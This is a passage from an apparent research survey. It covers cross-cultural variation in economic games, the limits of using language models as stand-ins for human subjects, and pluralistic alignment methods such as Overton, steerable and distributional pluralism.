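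The highest and lowest averages in the table come from two of the smallest samples, so the true range may be narrower. Henrich and colleagues point out that their samples averaged 38 pairs, compared with 29 in a well-known study of students in four countries. Samples of that size are enough to show that averages differ, but they give only a rough picture of each distribution. One Quichua proposer, for example, accounts for seven percentage points of that group's distribution.

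### Similar averages, different shapes

The public goods game shows how much an average can leave out. The researchers ran it under the same rules with the Machiguenga and with students at the University of Michigan. On average, the students contributed 43% of their money and the Machiguenga 22%. But similar shares of each group contributed nothing (33% of the students and 38% of the Machiguenga). Most of the gap between the averages came from the 26% of students who contributed everything, which none of the Machiguenga did.

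Students in such games typically contribute 40% to 60% on average, with clusters of players who contribute nothing or everything. The Tsimane average of 54% falls in that range, but only 5% of Tsimane players contributed nothing and only 1.5% contributed everything.

In the dictator game, the Tsimane gave away 32% of the money on average, close to the 28% in Engel's pooled results. But every Tsimane player gave something, while more than a third of the dictators in Engel's data gave nothing. Among the Hadza, the most common gift was 10%. The Orma, herders in Kenya, most often gave half, with a second peak at 20%.

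### Why the groups differ

How much people gain from working together and how often they buy and sell in markets predicted a society's average ultimatum offer. Together these two features explained 68% of the variance between societies' averages. There were few societies, and the researchers ranked them on both features themselves, though switching neighbouring ranks hardly changed the results. Individual characteristics such as sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers. A silicon sampling persona that consists of such characteristics may therefore omit the local customs that matter most.

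Henrich and colleagues think players looked for a familiar situation that resembled the game. The Orma named the public goods game *harambee*, after the village collections that pay for schools and roads. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift creates an obligation to the giver, which may be why the Au refused generous offers.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, argue that such differences in interpretation may explain the results without any deep difference in psychology. The games give players free money and no information about the other person, so players must guess who has a right to the money. The Lamalera, who hunt whales in large crews, may see it as joint property. The Machiguenga and Tsimane, who farm on their own, may see it as theirs to keep. Baumard and Sperber suggest telling players in both kinds of group where the money came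 from and how the players are related, then checking whether the groups' choices still differ.

The instructions may have contributed to the problem. The 2001 paper describes identical protocols across the groups, but the 2005 paper reports some variation. In eight societies the instructions said the money was for the pair of players, while other sites used different wording. Baumard and Sperber expect this kind of detail to matter.

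Either way, the groups chose differently in these experiments, and a model that simulates the experiments has to reproduce those differences. The differences may not carry over to a real decision in which everyone knows who owns the money.

### Are Western students unusual?

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, extend the argument from economic games to behavioural science as a whole. They object to broad claims about human psychology based on samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They also argue that people in these societies are often outliers, for example in visual perception, fairness and cooperation. Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) calls the second claim the more controversial one. Baumard and Sperber accept the criticism of sampling and object mainly to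 how researchers interpret the cultural differences.

Whether students are outliers in the games depends on the measure. Their average ultimatum offer is well inside the range of the small-scale societies. They reject offers more often than most of these groups but less often than the Hadza and the Au. The distribution of their choices is more unusual, especially the large share who give nothing in the dictator game and the peaks at both extremes in the public goods game.

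However, the 15 societies can't replace students as a general human benchmark. The researchers chose these societies for their diversity, and most of the world's people live in large countries with markets. A sample of humanity needs to include those people in proportion to their numbers.

### Variation within and between countries

The Global Preference Survey comes much closer to such a sample. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90% of the world's population. Each country's sample was nationally representative and typically had about 1,000 people. The survey used 12 questions to measure six traits. The table shows how much of the variance in each trait lies between country averages; the rest lies within countries.

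| Trait | Example of what the survey asked | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Take money now, or more in 12 months? | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 would you donate? | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | How valuable a gift would you give a stranger who helped you? | 12.0% |
| Risk taking | Take a sure payment, or an even chance of a prize? | 9.0% |
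| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | Would you take revenge for unjust treatment, even at a cost? | 7.0% |

A model that gave everyone in a country the national average would therefore miss between 86.5% and 93% of the variation. Suppose two countries' average altruism differs by one standard deviation, a large gap, and that scores in each country follow a bell curve. If you pick one person at random from each country, the person from the less altruistic country will be the more altruistic of the two more than a fifth of the time.

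Some of the variation within countries is noise, because each trait was measured with only one to three questions and people don't always answer consistently. Averaging across 1,000 people in a country removes most of this noise. If half of the variance in patience within countries were noise, the share of variance between countries would rise from 13.5% to about 24%, still well below half. The questions were also hypothetical. Falk and colleagues chose them for how well they predicted decisions in experiments with real money, but they ran those experiments in Germany.

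National averages still matter for a benchmark, even if they explain little about individuals. People in the United States, Canada and Australia scored 0.73 standard deviations above the world average for patience, while South Americans scored 0.21 below it. If a model matched American answers perfectly, its answers would show much more patience than the average answer in much of the world.

### Students, other adults and the laboratory

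In the dictator game, students usually give 20% to 30% on average, and their most common gift is nothing. In a note to the 2005 paper, Henrich and colleagues report that other adults in industrialized societies give 40% to 50% on average and most often give half. GPT-4 splits the money equally in every dictator game, which is unusual compared with students but is the most common choice among these adults.

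The gap may be smaller than those figures suggest, since they come from only a few studies. *Social preferences across different populations* pools 144 results from the dictator game and 96 from the ultimatum game. In one of its main models, dictators gave about 6 percentage points less in laboratories than elsewhere, while ultimatum offers were about 3 points higher. But all except one of the laboratory studies used students, so the data cannot separate the effect of being a student from the effect of being in a laboratory.

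The same meta-analysis predicts dictator gifts of 36% in the least economically developed countries and 21% in the most developed. The corresponding ultimatum offers are much closer, at 42% and 38%. Engel's *Dictator games* also reports larger gifts in less developed countries. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that people in small-scale societies offered more in the ultimatum game if they were used to markets, because fear of rejection can raise an ultimatum offer but not a dictator's gift.

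*Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences?* compared students with the general population more directly, in a trust experiment. The two groups behaved very similarly, but the non-students repaid significantly more. Students who had been more generous in an unrelated donation were no more likely to sign up for experiments, so generous students do not seem to be overrepresented. A benchmark based on students may therefore understate how generous people are, by an amount that depends on the game.

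### How the rules change the benchmark

The same people can produce different benchmarks under different rules. In the standard dictator game, half of the subjects decide how much money to give and the other half only receive. In another version, everyone decides how much to give one person and receives whatever someone else gives them. Suppose each person who decides starts with $100 and keeps it all. The standard game leaves half of the subjects with $100 and the rest with nothing, while the other version leaves everyone with $100. People who care only about equality therefore have a reason to give in the standard game but not necessarily in the other version.

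In Engel's collection of experiments, people give less on average when everyone plays both roles, although online workers have given more under this rule. Repetition may matter too. In the meta-analysis across populations, average gifts were about 16 percentage points lower in repeated dictator games than in one-off games, but only four studies used repetition.

Henrich and colleagues expect the dictator game to be more sensitive to such details than the ultimatum game, where proposers who offer too little risk rejection. The dictator game is convenient for testing models, but this sensitivity makes it a rather unstable benchmark. A researcher who gives a model the standard instructions and compares it with people who played both roles may mistake a difference in rules for a difference between models and people.

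### When a pooled benchmark describes nobody

Pooling groups with different customs can create a distribution that fits none of the groups. Suppose two equally large groups play an ultimatum game with $100. People in group A customarily offer $50, and people in group B customarily offer $20.

| | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (invented) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% | $46 | $6.63 |
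| Group B (invented) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | $24 | $6.63 |
| Both groups pooled | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% | $35 | $12.85 |

The pooled distribution has two peaks, though each group's distribution has only one. A model that draws its offers from the pooled distribution has a total variation distance of zero from the pool but 0.40 from each group. When it simulates group A, it offers $20 in 35% of runs, although nobody in that group offers $20.

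Pooling the groups also makes an accurate model look too uniform. A model that reproduced group A exactly would have about half the pool's standard deviation, because 73% of the pooled variance in this example lies between the groups. In the Global Preference Survey, at most 13.5% of the variance in each trait lay between countries, so pooling countries should inflate the spread of those traits much less.

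The mix of participants affects the score as well. For each option,

pooled share = sum over groups of (group's share of the sample × share of that group choosing the option)

If group A made up 80% of the sample instead of half, the model that matched the original pool would be 0.24 away from the new pool, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Researchers can reweight a sample to match a stated population, but reweighting cannot add groups that are missing from the data. It is safer to tell the model which group it is simulating and score it on each group separately.

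### The people behind the AI comparisons

Many published comparisons of models with people use convenience samples. Mei and colleagues used students on a platform for classroom games, Taubenfeld and colleagues used mostly American and British annotators, and Cera Palatsi and colleagues used festival visitors. A nationally representative sample, such as those used in the American opinion surveys, is better for claims about that country but no better for claims about people in general.

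*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an unusual benchmark, villagers in Northeast India. The villagers had played the ultimatum game for stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Each model made 150 decisions in each condition.

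Four models consistently offered a larger share than the villagers, two consistently offered a smaller one, and whether the other four offered more or less depended on the stake. The villagers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that consistently did the same, but its offers were far lower than theirs.

The original experimenters worded the instructions to encourage low offers because they wanted to see how responders would react. The models received the same wording, so comparing them with these villagers is reasonable. But the villagers' offers are a poor guide to what people offer under neutral instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that four of the models are more generous than people in general.

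Polachek and colleagues also added a sentence telling the models to respond as humans would. This generally raised the models' offers, and several that were already more generous than the villagers became even more so. The instruction didn't specify which humans to imitate, and a model that followed it by offering half would match the most common offer among students.

This study covers one region, and comparisons across many countries have so far relied more on surveys than on games. In survey comparisons, a country can look close to a model merely because its people are evenly divided, as Mongolia did in Liu and colleagues' study.

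The choice of people to compare a model with should matter less for findings about uniformity than for findings about averages. In the ultimatum game, no group in the small-scale societies was as uniform as GPT-4. The highest concentration reported was among resettled Shona villagers, 69% of whom offered half. But whether a model is more generous than people can depend on whether those people are students, other adults or Hadza foragers.

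### AI-written answers in human samples

Online recruitment gives researchers quick access to people outside universities, but participants can have a language model do the task for them. Schaeffer and colleagues had to abandon their human comparison for the metaphor test because they suspected participants had done this.

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and detection software could recognize AI-written answers of the kind researchers use to check data quality. People identified the author correctly 76% of the time, and the researchers judged the software completely unusable. Models have improved greatly since then, so detection may now be harder.

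An accuracy of 76% is too low for cleaning a dataset. Suppose 10% of the answers come from AI and reviewers are right 76% of the time about both kinds. They would flag 29% of all answers, and only about a quarter of those would be from AI. Removing the flagged answers would cut the AI share from 10% to 3.4% but also discard 24% of the genuine answers. Choices between fixed options are even harder to check because they leave no text to inspect.

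Contamination makes models look more human. If a share c of the supposed human answers come from the model that a researcher is testing, then

measured total variation distance = (1 − c) × true distance

A model that always gives half in the dictator game has a distance of 0.80 from the invented human distribution used earlier. If a quarter of the human data had come, unnoticed, from the same model, the measured distance would be 0.60, and the human benchmark would have a taller peak at $50 than real people produce.

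Lebrun and colleagues don't estimate how common AI-written answers are. They cite a survey in which 27% of 709 responses may have come from bots, though not necessarily language models. Supervised laboratory sessions make this kind of cheating much harder, but they mostly return researchers to student samples. Older data are also free of chatbot answers, though people's choices may have changed since.

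## When a model stands in for human subjects, is the average enough?

The average is enough when a researcher only wants to know whether a treatment raises or lowers it, which is the sole aim of many experiments. The model must also reproduce the variation in people's choices if the researcher wants to decide how many people to recruit, predict how many will choose each option, or simulate a group whose members react to one another.

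### The case for averages

Suppose researchers want to know whether a message makes people more favourable to a carbon tax. They show it to a randomly chosen half of the participants (the treatment group) and compare that half's answers with everyone else's (the control group). The result is

average treatment effect = mean answer with the message − mean answer without it

The spread of the answers doesn't appear in this formula, so a model that gave the same answer for every simulated participant would still produce the correct effect if the message moved that answer by the right amount. The averages don't have to be right either. If a model rates the tax ten points too high in both groups, the error cancels in the subtraction.

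*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human subjects in 70 survey experiments. The experiments measured 476 treatment effects in nationally representative American samples, with 105,165 participants in total. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples of Americans would respond to each experiment's materials, and the researchers calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

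Simulated participants are accurate enough to be useful for screening. A team with 20 possible messages and money to test five could drop those the model ranks lowest. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of use in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, which compares simulated participants with people in three foreign-policy experiments, some of which involved group decisions. The treatments moved the simulated participants in the same direction as people, but the size of the effect could be wrong.

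Predicted effects can correlate perfectly with the real ones even if every prediction is exactly three times too large. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, note that simulations in earlier studies often got the direction of effects right but exaggerated their size.

### Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects

Researchers who simulate a new experiment have no real effect to check against, so they often check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji tested this check using an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries each received one of 11 climate interventions or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each person's profile and predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to do a task that paid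 for trees.

For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two standard regression models to human answers. The table gives errors in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average error per person | Average error in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regression models | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating the treatment effects were twice as large.

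The prompt with the lowest error per person included the answers of six similar people, but it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about the tree task, that error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This is surprising because the six people had received the same intervention as the simulated person, so their answers contained information about its effect.

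Behaviour was harder to predict than opinion. The simulated people acted on their beliefs much more consistently than real people do. Among real people, the correlation between belief in climate change and work on the tree task was only 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, it was 0.39 with a plain prompt and 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from values to action.

These results are strong evidence against judging a simulated experiment by how well it fits individual answers. They are weaker evidence on the value of matching the human spread, because Li and Ji's main measure of realism was the absolute error per person, which is lowest for a model that predicts the middle answer, and they ran the models at a temperature of 0. Larger models might do better, as might models fine-tuned on past experiments, which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried in *Finetuning LLMs for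 Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

### How a narrow spread makes the planned sample too small

Before an experiment, researchers estimate how many participants they need. The answer depends on the standardized effect, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (mean with treatment − mean without it) / standard deviation

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study comparing two groups needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. If a model predicts that difference exactly but has a third of the human standard deviation, its d is three times too large, and a study planned from it would recruit about a ninth of the people needed.

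| | People | Simulated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 6 points | 6 points |
| Standard deviation | 30 points | 10 points |
| Standardized effect (d) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Participants needed per group | 400 | 44 |

The effect looks three times as large as it is, so the planned sample is one-ninth the size it needs to be. With 44 real people in each group, the chance of detecting the effect is about 15%. The observed difference would have to exceed 12 points to be statistically significant, so an experiment that detected the effect would overestimate it by a factor of at least two.

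A spread this narrow is realistic. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's newspaper orders had a nearly correct average but about a third of the human standard deviation. Some of the human spread comes from inconsistency rather than lasting disagreement, but the planned experiment will have that noise too, so the calculation has to include it.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study, using each person's demographic and political characteristics. It rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then asked how many respondents a researcher would need to show that Americans had become more polarized since 2012, with polarization measured as the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one.

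| | Human answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the gap since 2012 | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 points | 16.1 points |
| People needed | 129 | 16 |

The narrow spread alone would make the sample almost four times too small, and the exaggerated increase accounts for the rest.

The simulated averages were all within one standard deviation of the human ones, but that is a loose standard when a standard deviation can be 20 points. The relationships between personal characteristics and ratings were less reliable. Of the relationships that Bisbee and colleagues estimated, 48% differed significantly between the simulated and human data, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt gave different results in April and July 2023, after OpenAI updated the model. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but the same sample-size arithmetic applies to any model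 whose answers vary too little.

Researchers can estimate the spread from human data instead of from the model. A pilot study with 50 people typically measures the standard deviation to within about 10%, and earlier data already exist for many survey questions.

### When extremes decide the outcome

In some settings, a few unusual people determine the result. Suppose 20 people bid in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. If their bids are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the average bid is $50 and the winner pays about $90. If simulated bidders have the same average but a third of the spread, their bids lie between about $33 and $67, and the winner pays only about $63.

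Predicting votes for small parties poses a similar problem. Suppose 8% of every demographic group supports a party that needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. A model that gives each persona's most likely vote predicts that the party will get no votes and no seats.

An average can also hide an effect completely. If a message makes half its readers ten points more favourable to a policy and the other half ten points less, the average treatment effect is zero. A researcher who wants to know whether the message divides people needs the distribution of opinions among both those who saw it and those who didn't.

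### The average person and the group

Economists argued about a related question long before language models. Many models of a whole economy treat all consumers as one "representative individual" whose choices equal the total of everyone's choices. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this is unjustified and often misleading. One obvious problem is that people with the same tastes and goods have no reason to trade, yet trade makes up much of an economy.

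The representative may also react differently from the people it represents when a policy changes. Kirman cites Kupiec and Sharpe's model of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The limit affects only some investors, so a representative built before the change no longer represents the group afterwards. An invented example with ten investors and a borrowing limit of $60 shows how this can happen.

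| | Borrowing before | Borrowing after |
|---|---|---|
| Five cautious investors | $0 each | $0 each |
| Five bold investors | $100 each | $60 each |
| Actual average | $50 | $30 |
| Prediction from the average investor | $50 | $50 |

The average investor borrows less than the limit, so a simulation with ten copies of that investor predicts no effect, but actual borrowing falls by 40%. The simulation gets even the average wrong because the average response of a varied group can differ from the response of an average person. The case for averages therefore depends on a model predicting people's average response, and a model that simulates only one typical person may be unable to do that.

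A representative individual is an equally poor guide to what people want. Kirman describes an example by Jerison in which the representative prefers one of two situations and everyone it represents prefers the other. This can happen because economists construct the representative's tastes to reproduce total purchases, which don't reveal how well off each person is. Jackson and Yariv later showed in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative who inherits the structure of a population's preferences exists only under very restrictive assumptions about those preferences.

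Sometimes even the right average and spread aren't enough. In a hypothetical bank run based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each of ten depositors withdraws their money once a certain number of others have.

| Number of others each depositor waits for | Average | Depositors who withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
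| 4.5 for everyone | 4.5 | 0 |

In the top row, each withdrawal triggers the next until the bank is empty. In the middle row, one depositor is slightly more patient, and the run stops after a single withdrawal. The two groups have almost the same average and standard deviation, and ten copies of the average depositor never start a run.

### Simulated markets

These examples show what can go wrong, but a group of models that vary too little may still behave roughly like a human group. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes repeated a laboratory experiment in which six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for accurate forecasts. In one version, higher forecasts raise the price, as in a speculative market:

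price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

In the other, higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect high prices grow more:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random amount

In both versions, the price stays near 60 if everyone forecasts 60. The researchers ran the markets with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024.

The models matched people's broad patterns, following price trends in the speculative market but not in the other one. In the farming version, prices settled within about 10 rounds for people, 10 to 15 for GPT-4 and about 25 for GPT-3.5. The results depended on how much of its earlier reasoning each model received. When GPT-4 had only its reasoning from the previous round, prices didn't settle.

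The models' forecasting strategies varied less than people's. In the speculative market, all the human participants followed trends, but one cluster started from the latest price and the other gradually adjusted their earlier forecasts. The models had no distinct cluster that started from the latest price.

This market is an easy test for models with too little variety, because the price in each round depends only on the average forecast. Differences between participants matter only through their effect on later averages. Unusual participants matter more in an auction or a bank run, so success in this experiment is weak evidence that models would simulate either event well.

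### Population shares

Pollsters and marketers often want to know how many people will choose each option, which requires the whole distribution. SimBench, the collection of 20 datasets that Hu and colleagues used to compare base and post-trained models, measures this directly. Its score comes from total variation distance (TV):

score = 100 × (1 − TV between model and people / TV between even split and people)

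The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, meaning its predictions had about two fifths less error than an even split. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even split.

Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They did very badly on belief in conspiracy theories, manipulative personality traits and how funny people find jokes. Accuracy also fell when Hu and colleagues asked the models for a particular group's answers instead of the whole population's, especially for groups defined by how religious they were.

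These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score higher.

### Predicting particular people

Digital twins have the hardest task because they have to match the right answer to the right person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much it helps to give a model personal information. They gave GPT-4.1 varying amounts of information about each person and compared its predictions with people's answers on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the answer scale.

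| Method | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The long questionnaire added almost nothing to accuracy but improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Predictions of 3 and 3 miss each rating by one point, and so do predictions of 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who feels less in control. A researcher who wants to know which customers will buy a product needs a high correlation.

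The twins also varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than people for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' averages differed from the human ones by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error to expect from surveying only five to ten people. An error of that size makes the twins a poor substitute for a survey, though it could cancel out when estimating a treatment effect if it were the same in both groups. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but performance remained modest at best.

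Individual predictions can help even when they are too weak to replace human subjects. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes running the experiment with real people and using a model's predictions to estimate the treatment effect more precisely. The predictions account for some of the differences between participants that would otherwise obscure the effect. If they correlate with people's answers at r, the best linear adjustment removes a share r² of the variance. For the twins' correlation of about 0.20, that is only 4%, equivalent to adding about 40 participants to an experiment with 1,000. A correlation of 0.50 would be equivalent to adding about 330.

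### Which target for which purpose

A model could reproduce the control group's answers perfectly but not respond to the treatment, or rank individuals well but get the population average wrong. Researchers therefore need to test a model on the kind of result their study will report.

| Purpose | What the model must get right | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | Which group has the higher average | How often it gets the direction right in past experiments |
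| Size of an effect in points | The difference between the averages | Average error against known effects, not correlation alone |
| Standardized effect or sample size | That difference and the human standard deviation | The same test, with the standard deviation taken from human data |
| Population shares | The share of people who choose each option | Distance from the human distribution, compared with an even split |
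| Outcome of a group | The mix of people and how they react to one another | Comparison of whole simulated groups with human groups |
| Individual prediction | Which person gives which answer | Correlation across people or a log score, compared with demographics alone |

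## What do pluralistic alignment proposals ask a model to do?

Pluralistic alignment means building AI that serves people whose values differ, rather than fitting it to one averaged set of values. Different proposals ask a model to describe every reasonable view, adopt whichever view a user specifies, or vary its answers the way answers vary across a population. Others change how developers combine people's preferences during training.

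### Three aims

Most of this work uses definitions from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for the field. They object that training a model on average preferences treats human disagreement as noise. They define three alternatives for a question x:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model gives all the reasonable answers, so its output M(x) equals the set of reasonable answers W(x). The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
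- **Steerable pluralism.** The model receives a perspective a, such as a moral theory or a culture, and its answer M(x, a) faithfully reflects that perspective.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model is as likely to give each answer as a target population is.

A model that gives all the reasonable answers to a question encourages the user to deliberate, whereas a model that gives only one may choose it arbitrarily and sway the user. Steerable models can serve people who don't share the model's default values. Distributional models can simulate a population, for example to try out a survey.

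Suppose a shop owner asks whether to refund a customer who returned a coat two days late, and 60% of people would give the refund while 40% would refuse.

| Aim | What the model does | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives every owner the case for a refund and the case for refusing | Leaves out one of the two views |
| Steerable | Recommends refusal to an owner who wants rules applied strictly | Recommends a refund anyway |
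| Distributional | Recommends a refund in about 60 of 100 conversations | Always recommends a refund |

The Overton reply would be the same if people split 90/10, because it depends on which views people hold, not on how many people hold each one.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) adds that anyone who claims to have met one of these aims must specify whose preferences count. For example, shop owners and customers might split differently over the coat. Of the 29 works in the paper's survey that specified both an aim and a real group of people, only four pursued Overton pluralism, and none of those four examined a particular country or subgroup.

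### When the model has to act

Now suppose the owner lets the model handle returns. It can explain both views to the customer, but it must still decide whether to pay the refund, and Overton pluralism doesn't settle that. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism requires long replies with room for several answers. A partial refund may be possible, but it is a third option that might be nobody's first choice.

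Steerable pluralism applies more easily to actions, provided that the owner's policy covers the case. Under distributional pluralism, the model would pay such refunds 60% of the time, but it would then treat customers in the same position differently. Sorensen and colleagues mention customer support as a setting where distributional pluralism may be undesirable. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into a single target can be useful when a system must choose an action.

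### Several views in one reply

Sorensen and colleagues also found that post-training usually moved models further from human answer distributions, which fits the evidence on why models' choices bunch together. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training doesn't simply destroy variety, because much of what used to vary between replies now appears within each reply.

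In one experiment, the base Llama 2 7B model and its chat version each gave five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 other open-ended questions. The chat model's answers to the same question shared more words with each other than the base model's did. On the controversial questions, its answers were also about eleven times as long as the base model's. GPT-4 sorted the answers to those questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while the chat model gave "both" much more often and was more consistent from one answer to the next.

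Lake and colleagues then checked what the chat model left out. When a base model's answer contained information missing from the chat model's reply, GPT-4 usually rated that answer unhelpful. They found little evidence that post-training had suppressed useful information.

This is good evidence that similar replies can each contain several views. But it comes from one small model released in 2023, and GPT-4 judged both coverage and helpfulness. The base model also received the bare questions and often answered them badly, so much of the material that could be lost was poor.

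The finding doesn't extend to tasks that require a single choice. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' study, most models often hedged when they could, but gave nearly uniform advice when they had to recommend one action.

### Training for Overton pluralism

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train models to include more views. Their data consist of social situations, each with at least five perspectives that a language model wrote, mostly from a collection that people had reviewed. The model lists perspectives and summarizes them, and its reward depends mainly on two quantities:

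coverage = reference perspectives matched / all reference perspectives

uniqueness = distinct perspectives in the reply / all perspectives in the reply

Software matches each perspective in the reply to at most one reference perspective, so a model can't score twice by rephrasing the same point. Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, uniqueness up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2. When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, replies kept getting longer during training.

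The table compares a trained model with models that were only prompted to give several views. The first score, out of 100, measures how strongly replies support the reference perspectives. The second, from 0 to 1, comes from an adapted version of OP-Bench, an outside benchmark of social and political questions.

| Model | Fu and colleagues' test | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
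| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |

Training clearly improved the small model on both tests. Its lead over GPT-5.4 on the first test is probably due partly to training on the same kind of data, since GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on the outside benchmark.

The reward also weights all reference perspectives equally, so a view held by 2% of people counts as much as one held by 60%. A shop owner who reads such a reply learns the arguments but not how many people hold each view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which should be feasible because models are better at describing a distribution than at reproducing it in their own choices.

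### Steering to an organization's policy

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) test steerable pluralism on decisions instead of written views. They check whether an AI model gives each fact in a case the same weight as an organization does. They fit one statistical model to the organization's past decisions and another to the AI model's decisions on the same cases, then compare the two sets of weights. Their score is 1 for the same pattern of weights, 0 for unrelated patterns and −1 for opposite ones.

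The first test used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Without guidance, ten AI models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. When Weller and Barkett described the court's weights in the prompt, eight of the ten moved closer to the court, three of them significantly. GPT-5.4-nano improved the most, from −0.21 to about 0.70.

The second test used historical German consumer credit decisions. Five models scored between −0.25 and 0.06 without guidance, and none scored above 0.21 with it. Their default policies also differed greatly. Of the same 600 applicants, half of whom the lender had rated as good risks, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. An organization that uses a model without specifying a policy is therefore using the model's default policy.

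With guidance, the models gave more weight to factors such as the length of the loan, but not to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which had affected the lender's decisions. They may have resisted discrimination, or they may be bad at adopting any unfamiliar policy. The task may also have been too hard for them, since their accuracy without guidance was 44% to 54%, close to chance. If they did resist discrimination, the result counts as a failure of steerability, although many people would want models to resist it.

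### Choosing a jury

Developers can also change whose judgements determine the answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for software that detects toxic comments. Such software usually learns the majority's label for each comment, but this system learns to predict how each rater would label a new one. The user specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system draws raters who fit, predicts their judgements and combines them. It repeats the draw many times to get a stable verdict.

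Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries whose share of non-White people was 2.9 times the share implicit in a large dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The method also predicted individual raters' ratings more accurately than a standard model, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

The composition of the jury could also decide the coat dilemma. Suppose 80% of customers and 40% of shop owners favour a refund. A jury with equal numbers of each would support the refund, with 60% in favour. If owners outnumber customers four to one, support falls to 48% and the jury refuses. The method makes the jury's composition explicit, but each verdict still goes entirely to one side.

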